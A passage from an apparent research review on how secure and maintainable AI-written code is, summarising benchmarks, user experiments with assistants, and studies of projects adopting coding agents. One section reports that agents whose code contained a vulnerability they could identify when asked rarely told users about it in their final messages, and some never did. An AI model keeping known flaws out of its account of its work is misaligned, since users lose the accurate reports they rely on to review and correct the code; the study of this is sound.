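Zhao, Wang and colleagues built SusVibes, the benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026), in a similar way. They searched open-source Python projects for changes that had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version just before the fix, deleted the feature and asked agents to write it again. On 186 such tasks, the agent program SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, produced working code 57.0% of the time and code that was both working and secure 11.8% of the time, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. In one, a password check returned early for some accounts, so an attacker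 could work out which usernames existed by timing the replies. The security tests came mostly from the projects' own fixes, and reviewers revised those that seemed tied to one particular solution. Some tests may still have this problem, because Wu and colleagues point to one that checks whether the code calls a certain protective function.

These numbers don't show whether agents write more or less secure code than people. SusVibes includes only features for which a human had written a vulnerable version, so the human failure rate is 100% by construction, compared with 79.3% for the agents. A fair comparison would also have to include features that people had got right the first time.

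A few studies compare AI and human code on the same work. *SWE-bench* is a standard collection of real bug reports with the developers' repairs. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) looked for new vulnerabilities in repairs to these bugs and, after manual checks, confirmed nine from Llama 3.3 and two from the developers. Those numbers are small, and Llama 3.3 is an old model that worked without an agent's tools. The projects had also reviewed the developers' repairs before merging them, so the study compares unreviewed AI code with reviewed human code.

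*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) finds that the answer depends on the language and the type of flaw. The models it tested tended to make fewer buffer errors than people but more concurrency and injection errors. Command injection, where an attacker inserts an operating system command, appeared 598 times in the human code and 1,088 times in code from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, cites a study by Chong and colleagues in which GPT-4o's solutions to C programming puzzles had 11.2% more security issues than human ones. That count came from a scanner, which has the weaknesses already described. Together, these comparisons suggest that the models' code is less secure, but most of the models are old and the conditions were rarely equal. As Egli and Balebako note, a test that resembled human work would probably have the coder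 review the program for security, which the benchmarks above usually don't do.

### Agents copy the flaws around them

Most professional programming adds to code that already exists. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that both worked and was secure on 20.0% of tasks when it filled in functions, and on 30.7% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project. They suspect that surrounding code makes an agent more likely to repeat the original design, including its flaws.

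In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents reproduce vulnerabilities from existing code. They took 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Each task required the agent to write code where a memory error was a known danger, and the project already contained code that did a similar job. The researchers prepared two versions of each project, one where the similar code had the necessary safety check and one where it didn't, and gave the agent the same request in both. They then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the error.

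All five models did much worse with the insecure example, including the two newest, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Success rates fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91% to 42%.

That 35.4-point difference is between a good example and a bad one, so it combines the help from the first with the harm from the second. Sun and colleagues separated the two in a second experiment. Agents wrote 96 web applications in folders that were empty or held other applications the new one didn't depend on. Compared with an empty folder, having insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of new applications that worked and were secure by 3.4 points on average, and having secure ones raised it by 4.4. The larger effect in the C and C++ projects makes sense, because the agent had to read the existing code there to do its job. But there were few of those tasks,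 and the researchers picked them because similar code was available to copy. They also counted a program as working if it compiled.

If a team accepts the copied flaw, the next agent has two bad examples to follow. Sun and colleagues worry that code bases could slowly get worse this way. Their experiments cover only one round of changes, although agents told to follow the existing style did copy more when there was more insecure code nearby. People copy code too, and the study had no human group, so it can't show that agents are worse.

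### Asking for secure code

If agents leave out protections because nobody requested them, asking for them should help. Wu and colleagues retested four models with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of working programs, secure or not, hardly changed.

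So for three of the four models, much of the problem was a specification failure, meaning they could write the protection but hadn't been told it was needed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the one-sentence reminder eliminated roughly a third of the working but vulnerable programs, about the same proportion that He and colleagues found when they told agents about ordinary hidden requirements. Close to half of the model's working programs were still vulnerable. The general reminder to be secure didn't specify which data was private, and it did little for the tasks about private information or about servers fetching forbidden addresses.

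Security instructions helped much less in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Their agents had a light reminder about security from the start, so the 11.8% baseline already includes any effect it had. When the agent had to list the likely weakness types before it began, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked at all fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Telling the agent the exact weakness type raised the working and secure share to 15.1%, about six more tasks out of 186 than the baseline. The agent's own lists averaged seven weakness types per task, when usually only one applied, and often missed that one. Claude 4 Sonnet is also older than the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and newer models may have more security knowledge that a reminder can prompt them to use.

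Instructions also affect copying. In the C and C++ projects, a general security hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% when the similar code was secure, but only to 68% when it wasn't. The ordinary instruction to follow the project's structure and style widened the difference between secure and insecure examples to 55 points. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed it. In the web applications, though, Sun and colleagues found that the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code compared with the style instruction. The agents seemed to rely less on all of the existing code, without getting better at telling secure code from insecure code.

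A specific security request probably helps more than a general one. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), which also found programs that passed their public tests and were still exploitable, recommends that specifications name the checks they need. But the person asking has to know what those checks are. Safer components avoid this problem because nobody has to remember to ask for the checks. In the YAML tasks that Santos de Moura and colleagues ran, the Python prompt imported a library whose unsafe loader was easy to use, and 80% of the working programs were vulnerable. The JavaScript library was safe by default, and none of the working programs that used it were vulnerable.

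### Do models know when their code is insecure?

A model that writes insecure code would be much safer to use if it flagged that code as risky. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, generated 36,000 Python programs with three models and asked each model how likely its program was to be secure. They then attacked the programs. The model rated its program at least 80% likely to be secure, but the program failed the researchers' test, in 17.5% of cases for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 33.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 38.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

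These figures probably overstate how badly the models judge security. The researchers told the model to assume that the program worked, but counted a program as secure only if it actually worked. A broken program with no vulnerability therefore counted against a model that had correctly called it safe. Another comparison in the same paper gives lower rates of 9.0% to 16.9% on these tasks. The rates rose above 70% when the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in larger projects, where a repair had to compile and pass the project's tests as well as stop the attack. The models were also small or old. Still, their stated confidence was a poor reason to skip a review.

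Current models can identify many of their own mistakes when asked. Sun and colleagues returned to the vulnerable C and C++ programs and had three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review the code they had just written, asking only whether it contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the exact vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation to explain their choices, they answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

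Without that question, the agents rarely told users about the flaw. In their final messages, Claude Opus 5.5 raised a concern about it for 11.8% of the vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 never mentioned it.

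## Do developers write less secure code when they have an AI assistant?

Developers can reject or repair a model's code or ask for something else, and they might have introduced the same vulnerability on their own. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, warns against concluding from "models generate insecure code" that "developers who use models ship more insecure code". Only an experiment with an unaided control group can test the second statement.

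Many people already consider it settled that developers write less secure code with an AI assistant. The widely read security blog Schneier on Security published a post titled *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, based on a single experiment. Four other experiments have tested this, and none found a clear loss of security.

### The experiment behind the claim

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, recruited 47 people, of whom 66% were undergraduates, 19% graduate students and only 15% professional programmers. They gave 33 participants, chosen at random, access to codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI coding model. The other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. Participants had up to two hours for six short tasks, one of which the researchers later dropped because its wording was too vague. Two raters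 graded every answer for correctness and security.

| Task | Language | Fully secure, with assistant | Fully secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text | C | 21% | 14% |

The file task needs the same protection as the archive importer, because the program must refuse any path outside the folder `/safedir`. The assistant's code often checked only how the path began, so `/safedir/../secrets` would get through. One participant added the restriction to the prompt, still received this check and submitted it. The people who got the task right either knew about the problem beforehand or found it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants with the assistant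 searched less, which would explain some of their insecure answers.

The assistant, a weak tool by later standards, didn't help people write correct code either. On the encryption task, 67% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 79% of the control group. The assisted group also did worse on the signing and database tasks.

The evidence is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests in calling the assisted code "significantly less secure". Some simple comparisons are statistically significant. But when the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and years of programming, the p-value was 0.056. This means that if the assistant had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur 5.6% of the time, and the usual threshold for significance is 5%. No single task's difference remained significant after correcting for the five separate analyses.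 The best estimate is still that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, which would matter a great deal if correct.

The control group had 14 people, so each person moves its percentages by seven points. On the database task, according to the paper's text, 36% of programs written with the assistant and 7% of those written without it were open to SQL injection, where a user's input runs as a database command. That difference is statistically significant. But the entries in the paper's table add up to 21% without the assistant, and with that figure the difference could easily be chance.

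### Four experiments that found no clear harm

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes become vulnerabilities. Half received suggestions from code-cushman-001, a less powerful model than the one Perry and colleagues used. Three of the researchers then spent 22 hours reading the submissions together without knowing which group each came from.

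The 10% in the common summary of this result, "at most 10% more critical bugs", is the limit the researchers tested against, not a measured increase. Because a small experiment can miss a real difference, they used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out anything worse than a limit set beforehand. For code that compiled, the data ruled out more than 10% extra severe bugs per line (p = 0.04). For code that also passed its tests, the data fell just short of ruling this out (p = 0.06), even though the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe bugs per line in that code.

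The result reverses when bugs are counted per function instead of per line. The assisted students wrote longer programs, and their compiling functions contained 2.21 severe bugs each, compared with 2.09 for the control group. They also wrote more functions that passed the tests, with 278 severe bugs in 124 functions, compared with 180 in the control group's 84. The assistant seems to have led to more working code with about the same density of bugs. Its suggestions were also about as buggy as the code the students typed themselves, which made up 60% of the assisted group's lines and accounted for 63% of its bugs.

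In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, all but two of them students, write two C programs, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. Each program was scored on the percentage of possible weaknesses it avoided. On the easier task, a sign-in function, the median score was 82 with or without Copilot. On the harder task, a program that carried out a file of transactions, the median was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who finished both tasks, eight wrote the more secure program with Copilot and nine wrote it without. If the difference on the harder task is real, Asare and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation: struggling programmers settle for any solution rather than a secure one, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions doesn't drop under time pressure.

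Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They hired 159 developers on the freelancing site Upwork to write part of a Python web application in which users register, log in and keep a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers scored the 138 programs that worked, giving one point for each of five security protections. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. No two groups differed significantly, although the difference between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065).

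| Flaw in working programs | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a user's text runs as code in someone else's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site sends requests in a logged-in user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

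Most of the improvement came from passwords and databases, where the standard protections are well known. An assistant can remind a developer to scramble passwords before storing them, for example. It made little difference to request forgery, which only four participants mentioned trying to prevent.

Each additional five years or so of programming experience raised the odds of including a protection by 23%, according to the paper's results table (its text also gives 43%). Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't replace experience, but their data don't show that experience matters more than the tool. In the same table, paid Gemini raised the odds by 54%, though that estimate is less certain.

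Participants with no security background scored 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini, while those with a security background scored 1.81 and 2.00. We would expect this pattern if models supply requirements that users forget, but the groups had only 19 to 31 people each, so the finding is tentative, though worth following up.

Only one of the five experiments used professionals throughout. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 freelance developers with at least a year of Java experience and told them that security would count. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and one without it. One task required a program that opened an encrypted connection to a server. The other required a program that counted the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, which lets an application read someone's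 data without learning their password.

All 44 connection programs worked, and developers finished them in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the OAuth task, Copilot raised the share of working programs from 45% (10 of 22) to 91% (20 of 22) and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker holding a certificate for some other site could pose as the server.

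By this count, Copilot didn't make anyone's code less secure. But it doubled the number of insecure OAuth programs that worked, and working programs are much more likely to reach users than broken ones.

### The five experiments side by side

| Experiment | Participants | Assistant | Task | Security | Confidence in security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, 15% professionals | Codex (davinci-002) | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Fewer secure answers on four of five tasks; p = 0.056 overall | Higher with AI on every task |
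| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex (cushman-001) | Shopping list in C | No more than 10% extra severe bugs per line in code that compiled | Not measured |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, two professionals | Copilot | Two C programs | Same on the easier task; higher on the harder one, not significant | Higher with AI on the harder task |
| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly working developers | Gemini, free and paid | Python web application | 1.81 without AI, 2.07 free, 2.26 paid, out of 5; not significant | 5.23, 5.41 and 5.48 out of 7 |
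| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Two Java tasks | No fully secure solution in either group | Same share felt secure with and without AI |

### Why the results differ

Improvements in models after 2022 can't fully explain the difference in results, because Sandoval and colleagues used a weaker model than Perry and colleagues and still found no harm. The quality of the suggestions clearly matters, though. Jost and colleagues cite an experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professionals, in which those who used a deliberately poisoned coding tool were more likely to write insecure code.

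Language and task probably matter too. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, the assisted group did worse on every task except the one in C, which is the only language Sandoval and colleagues and Asare and colleagues tested. The harm appeared in Python and JavaScript tasks where security depended on choosing the right library or call. Sandoval thinks the answer could change for web software, where injection and login flaws dominate. Jost and colleagues tested web software with a newer model, and SQL injection was less common with Gemini. No experiment varied the model while keeping the task and language fixed, so how much each contributed is unknown.

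Very high failure rates can also hide harm. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, all 22 unaided connection programs were insecure, so Copilot could not have raised that share. The experiment could have shown a benefit but did not, although zero successes in 22 attempts would be unsurprising even if the true success rate were as high as 13%. The Gemini experiment had little room to show harm on request forgery, because 96% of the unaided programs had the flaw. In both cases, a finding of "no difference" is weak evidence about whether the assistant would hurt a developer who normally avoids these flaws.

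Most of the experiments were also too small to detect a moderate effect. Jost and colleagues chose a sample size of 159 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, but then had to leave out 21 programs that didn't work.

Leaving out broken programs may also bias the comparison against the assistant. Fewer than half of the unaided developers got OAuth working, and those who did were probably the stronger ones. Comparing only working programs therefore means comparing the stronger unaided developers with almost everyone in the assisted group.

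### What is left of the common claim

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI assistants make developers' code less secure. That claim rests mainly on one experiment with an early model and 14 people in the control group, and the largest experiment suggests the opposite. In the largest experiment, the plausible effect of free Gemini ranges from 12% lower to 93% higher odds of including each protection, so a large loss of security on that task is unlikely.

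The evidence also doesn't show that AI-assisted code is safe. Sandoval warns that "no worse than control" does not mean safe, since both of his groups wrote many bugs. The narrower claim that assistants can help people write working code much more than they help them write secure code fits the evidence better. The clearest case is Mousavi and colleagues' OAuth task, where twice as many programs worked with AI assistance but still none were fully secure.

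Even that may not apply to experts, because none of the experiments selected people for their security knowledge. The two that relied mainly on working developers, by Jost and colleagues and by Mousavi and colleagues, set only modest entry requirements. The tools have also changed. In the Codex and Copilot experiments, people typed much of the code themselves and accepted suggestions as they went. An agent that writes a whole feature leaves them with far more code they haven't thought through line by line, and none of the five experiments tested that way of working.

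### Feeling secure

Perry and colleagues also found that, on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on average than the control group did, even though their answers were usually less secure. Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. On the file task, those with insecure solutions gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 for the few whose solutions were secure. On most tasks, people without security experience copied the assistant's output more often than those with experience (25% of the time versus 7% on the database task).

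Later experiments suggest that overconfidence is common with or without AI. In the Gemini experiment, developers without AI rated the security of their programs at 5.23 out of 7 while missing more than three of the five protections. Any extra confidence with AI is justified if the work improves by as much. Developers using Gemini gave slightly higher ratings (5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid one), and their programs also scored higher on security. Asare and colleagues also found more confidence with Copilot on the harder task, where the assisted programs scored better.

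Mousavi and colleagues asked the professionals in their study whether they had solved each task securely. The professionals agreed that they had for 31 of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and 31 of the 44 done without it, but none of those solutions was fully secure. They explicitly recognised that their solution was insecure in three cases with Copilot and eight without it. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction Perry and colleagues would predict.

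### Asking for a security review afterwards

The same professionals rarely asked Copilot about security, although they knew the researchers would grade them on it. Only seven mentioned security in a prompt, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert and still got a program that accepted any certificate. Copilot fixed the problem when he asked it to double-check the code for security. The other asked for a security review and received sensible advice about storing credentials, but ended the task without following it.

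To find out how much a routine review would help, Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 saved conversations and added one request: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". For the connection task, the results were good:

- Copilot corrected 13 of 14 programs that used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify one.
- It fixed the single program that accepted any certificate.
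- It added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases, and recommended the check in 45% of the rest.

The request achieved very little for OAuth. Copilot advised against leaving application secrets in files but couldn't remove the ones developers had already put there. Its suggestions for protecting access tokens, such as using hidden files, were too weak. It didn't mention three other missing protections, including the one that stops an attacker from using an intercepted login code.

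A follow-up request takes seconds, so it is probably worth making a habit. But a developer who sees Copilot find and fix two flaws, as it did on the connection task, might reasonably believe that the review is complete, when the same request on a harder task misses most of the flaws. The test used GPT-4o, and newer models may do better, but they may still not fix the risks they recognise. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), which tests coding agents without human participants, finds that the agents often recognise a risk and fail to deal with it.

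### From writing securely to reviewing for security

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines why people who know about security do not ask an AI assistant for it. The researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro through an agent that can edit files. The engineers chose to add a feature, start a project or fix a bug, and the instructions did not mention security.

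None of the 14 participants asked for security in their first prompt (one passage in the paper says 12 of the 14 didn't), even though they had just discussed it in the session. Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Someone who writes a database query by hand has to decide how to insert the user's text, and may remember the danger then. Asking an assistant for a working feature skips that decision, so the developer notices the danger only if they look for it later, when the code already runs and they want to move on.

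Two engineers did catch flaws that nobody had pointed out. One, checking code for updating user profiles, noticed that it took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile by changing a number. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack that he admitted he hadn't considered. The two belonged to different experience groups, and in general, how long engineers had worked before AI tools arrived didn't predict who would notice problems. The most experienced had only five years, though, so the study provides little evidence about senior engineers.

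The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that these engineers would have thought of security sooner if they had written the code themselves. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, developers working without AI missed nearly all the same protections. People may also take less care in a study than at work. One engineer who was satisfied with the assistant's output said he wouldn't have been in his actual job. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 people, about 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. Such checks catch these flaws only if they cover more than whether the code works. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, one participant wrote tests for the assistant's message-signing code, saw it pass them all and submitted it with the flaw.

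## What happens to the quality of real software projects that adopt AI?

Nobody had to maintain the programs that developers wrote in the security experiments. In a real project, other people read, fix and build on the code for years, so it also has to be maintainable, meaning easy to understand and change. A function with a dozen nested conditions may pass every test and resist every attack, but still take the next developer a day to understand. Maintainability is part of substantive quality, and problems with it can take months to show.

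### Can other developers build on AI-assisted code?

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a two-phase experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application, producing 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. If AI-assisted code is harder to understand, the developers who received it should have taken longer or left the code in worse shape.

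| | Extending AI-assisted code (40 people) | Extending unassisted code (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth (automatic maintainability score, 1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| How productive they felt (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in the second phase and had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The data are consistent with anything from a saving of 90 minutes to a loss of 38 minutes. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

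The first phase wasn't randomised. The AI group consisted of people who already liked working with AI, and it included more Java beginners, which probably made their code worse if it had any effect. They still finished 31% faster by median time, and the next developer had no measurable trouble with their code. People who extended AI-assisted code made an overcomplicated method worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for unassisted code, but they also removed such methods more often (20% of cases, compared with 9%).

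The experiment dates from late 2024, when most participants used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. It covers a single round of changes to an application of about 2,500 lines, so problems that build up over many changes wouldn't appear.

### Speed and complexity after adoption

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects over time as they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. Projects can store a Cursor settings file, so the researchers searched GitHub for these files and treated the date of a project's first one as its adoption date. They found 806 adopters and matched them with 1,380 projects that had no such file but used the same programming languages and had been growing or shrinking in similar ways.

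The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects that didn't. This avoids crediting Cursor with changes that were happening everywhere. For example, if warnings from a code scanner rose by 50% in the adopting projects and by 15% in the matched ones over the same months, the estimated effect of adoption would be an increase of about 30%, since 1.50 / 1.15 is about 1.30. They fitted a model to all the months without Cursor, used it to predict each adopter's results without the tool, and compared those predictions with the actual results. The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. Their trends were parallel before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

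Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* to projects that began accepting pull requests from autonomous agents. A pull request is a proposed code change that maintainers can merge, send back or reject. The researchers separated projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from those that already used an AI code editor.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
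|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines of code added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Scanner warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as much code as expected in the first month. That gain was gone after two months, but the increases in warnings and code complexity remained.

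Much of the increase in warnings may come from projects having more code for a scanner to check. When the researchers used a second model to compare projects that were growing in similar ways, Cursor adopters no longer had more warnings, but their code was still about 9% more complex. This suggests that Cursor mostly lets people add ordinary code faster, and that the code is somewhat harder to follow. The two results don't fully agree, however, because the first model also adjusted for project size and still showed 30% more warnings.

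He, Miller and colleagues also found that complexity slows later work, which might explain why the brief speedup ended. But they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They think many developers probably also got frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

The outcome measures are indirect. A scanner warning may be a false alarm, and the complexity score was designed for code that humans write and read. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not carry over to companies with mandatory review. In the agent study, projects that already used an AI editor had unusually high complexity two months before their first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

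Written instructions for the agent might help. *A Few Pages of Markdown*, a 2026 paper on projects that adopted coding agents, links such files to a smaller loss of quality. But every project in the Cursor study had a settings file of this kind, and their code still became more complex.

Most of these projects adopted their tools by mid-2025, and current models may well write simpler code. The effect of code volume is more likely to persist, because an agent that writes better code faster still leaves people with more code to maintain.

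### What happens to agents' changes after a merge

Individual changes by agents look better than the project averages would suggest. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from humans. It searched the added code for suspicious security patterns, such as a password written into the program, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'.

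| Author | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Human | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from humans. None of the agents' changes needed more follow-up work per line than human changes did.

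These numbers have some serious weaknesses. Pattern searches can find a password in the code but not a missing permission check. Kraishan counted a later commit to the same file as a revert if its message resembled one, so some of those commits may have undone a different change. Fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from the same projects as the human ones. People may also give agents the easy jobs. Claude Code had the highest rate of suspicious security patterns, at 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans.

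The data end in July 2025, so the ranking of products is weak evidence about the current versions. The products differed from one another more than agents as a group differed from people, and that finding is more likely to still hold.

A project's quality can still decline if it merges far more changes, even when each one is about as good as a human's. The number of later edits is also an ambiguous measure, because few edits could mean either that the code is fine or that nobody is looking at it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers change agent-written code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those changes are corrections.

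### Would maintainers accept the code?

Maintainers accept most of what some agents submit. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates the chance of a merge at 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex. But a merge is weak evidence of quality. Watanabe and colleagues, cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), found that nearly half of the merged Claude Code pull requests had needed human revision first. Rejection, in turn, is weak evidence of poor quality. Peralta and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

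METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a more controlled test. It took AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench that marks a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of these patches as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before.

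The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even good reviewers disagree with past decisions about a third of the time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

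The maintainers rejected many of the patches even though they knew the patches had passed automated tests. Some of the rejected patches broke something else in the project or didn't fix the bug. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so part of the problem was too little polish. Most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from tidier code.

METR warns against reading this as a direct comparison between humans and AI. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches had already been through review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the test was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

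Newer benchmarks suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source maintainers built the tasks and defined what they would be willing to merge, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch gets zero if it fails any essential requirement and loses points for other faults. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 on the 100 hardest tasks, according to the model directory LLM Reference. That is an average score on deliberately difficult work, not the percentage of the model's everyday patches that maintainers would accept. On a similar benchmark by Snorkel AI (2026), which also sells AI services, Kimi K3's solutions were both correct and "tasteful" 20.2% of the time.

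Automatic tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request sometimes check for one particular solution. METR looked for this problem in its own sample and found only one bug, out of 27, where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

### Developers misjudge their own speed

METR also ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (plausibly anywhere from 2% to 39%), but it's hard to reconcile with what the developers believed.

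The slowdown probably no longer applies. In a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though either figure could be due to chance. METR thinks the real gains were larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, so the times aren't for work of equal quality.

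Developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more for this subject than the slowdown. They can check their speed with a clock, but a flaw in their code may stay hidden for years. If they can be this wrong about speed, their survey reports that AI has improved their code deserve little weight.

### Vulnerabilities outside the laboratory

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* examined 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. Running several scanners over the code and checking the warnings by hand confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of them, or about 2%, compared with 40% of the programs in Pearce and colleagues' early test of Copilot.

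The two percentages measure different things. Many requests in ordinary conversations carry no security risk. The 2% is also a minimum, because the researchers confirmed only problems that a scanner had flagged, and many of the snippets were fragments without the surrounding program. They conclude that AI code is about as likely to be vulnerable as code written by developers. The snippets came from older models. Three newer ones, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each detected 44 to 46 of the 56 vulnerabilities and fixed 42 to 44. They also raised false alarms, including several about a single harmless line that wrote a message to an error log.

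To find flaws that AI introduced into published software, Georgia Tech's *Vibe Security Radar* tries to trace entries in public vulnerability databases, known as CVEs, back to AI tools. By 24 March 2026, it had linked 78 CVEs to AI. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

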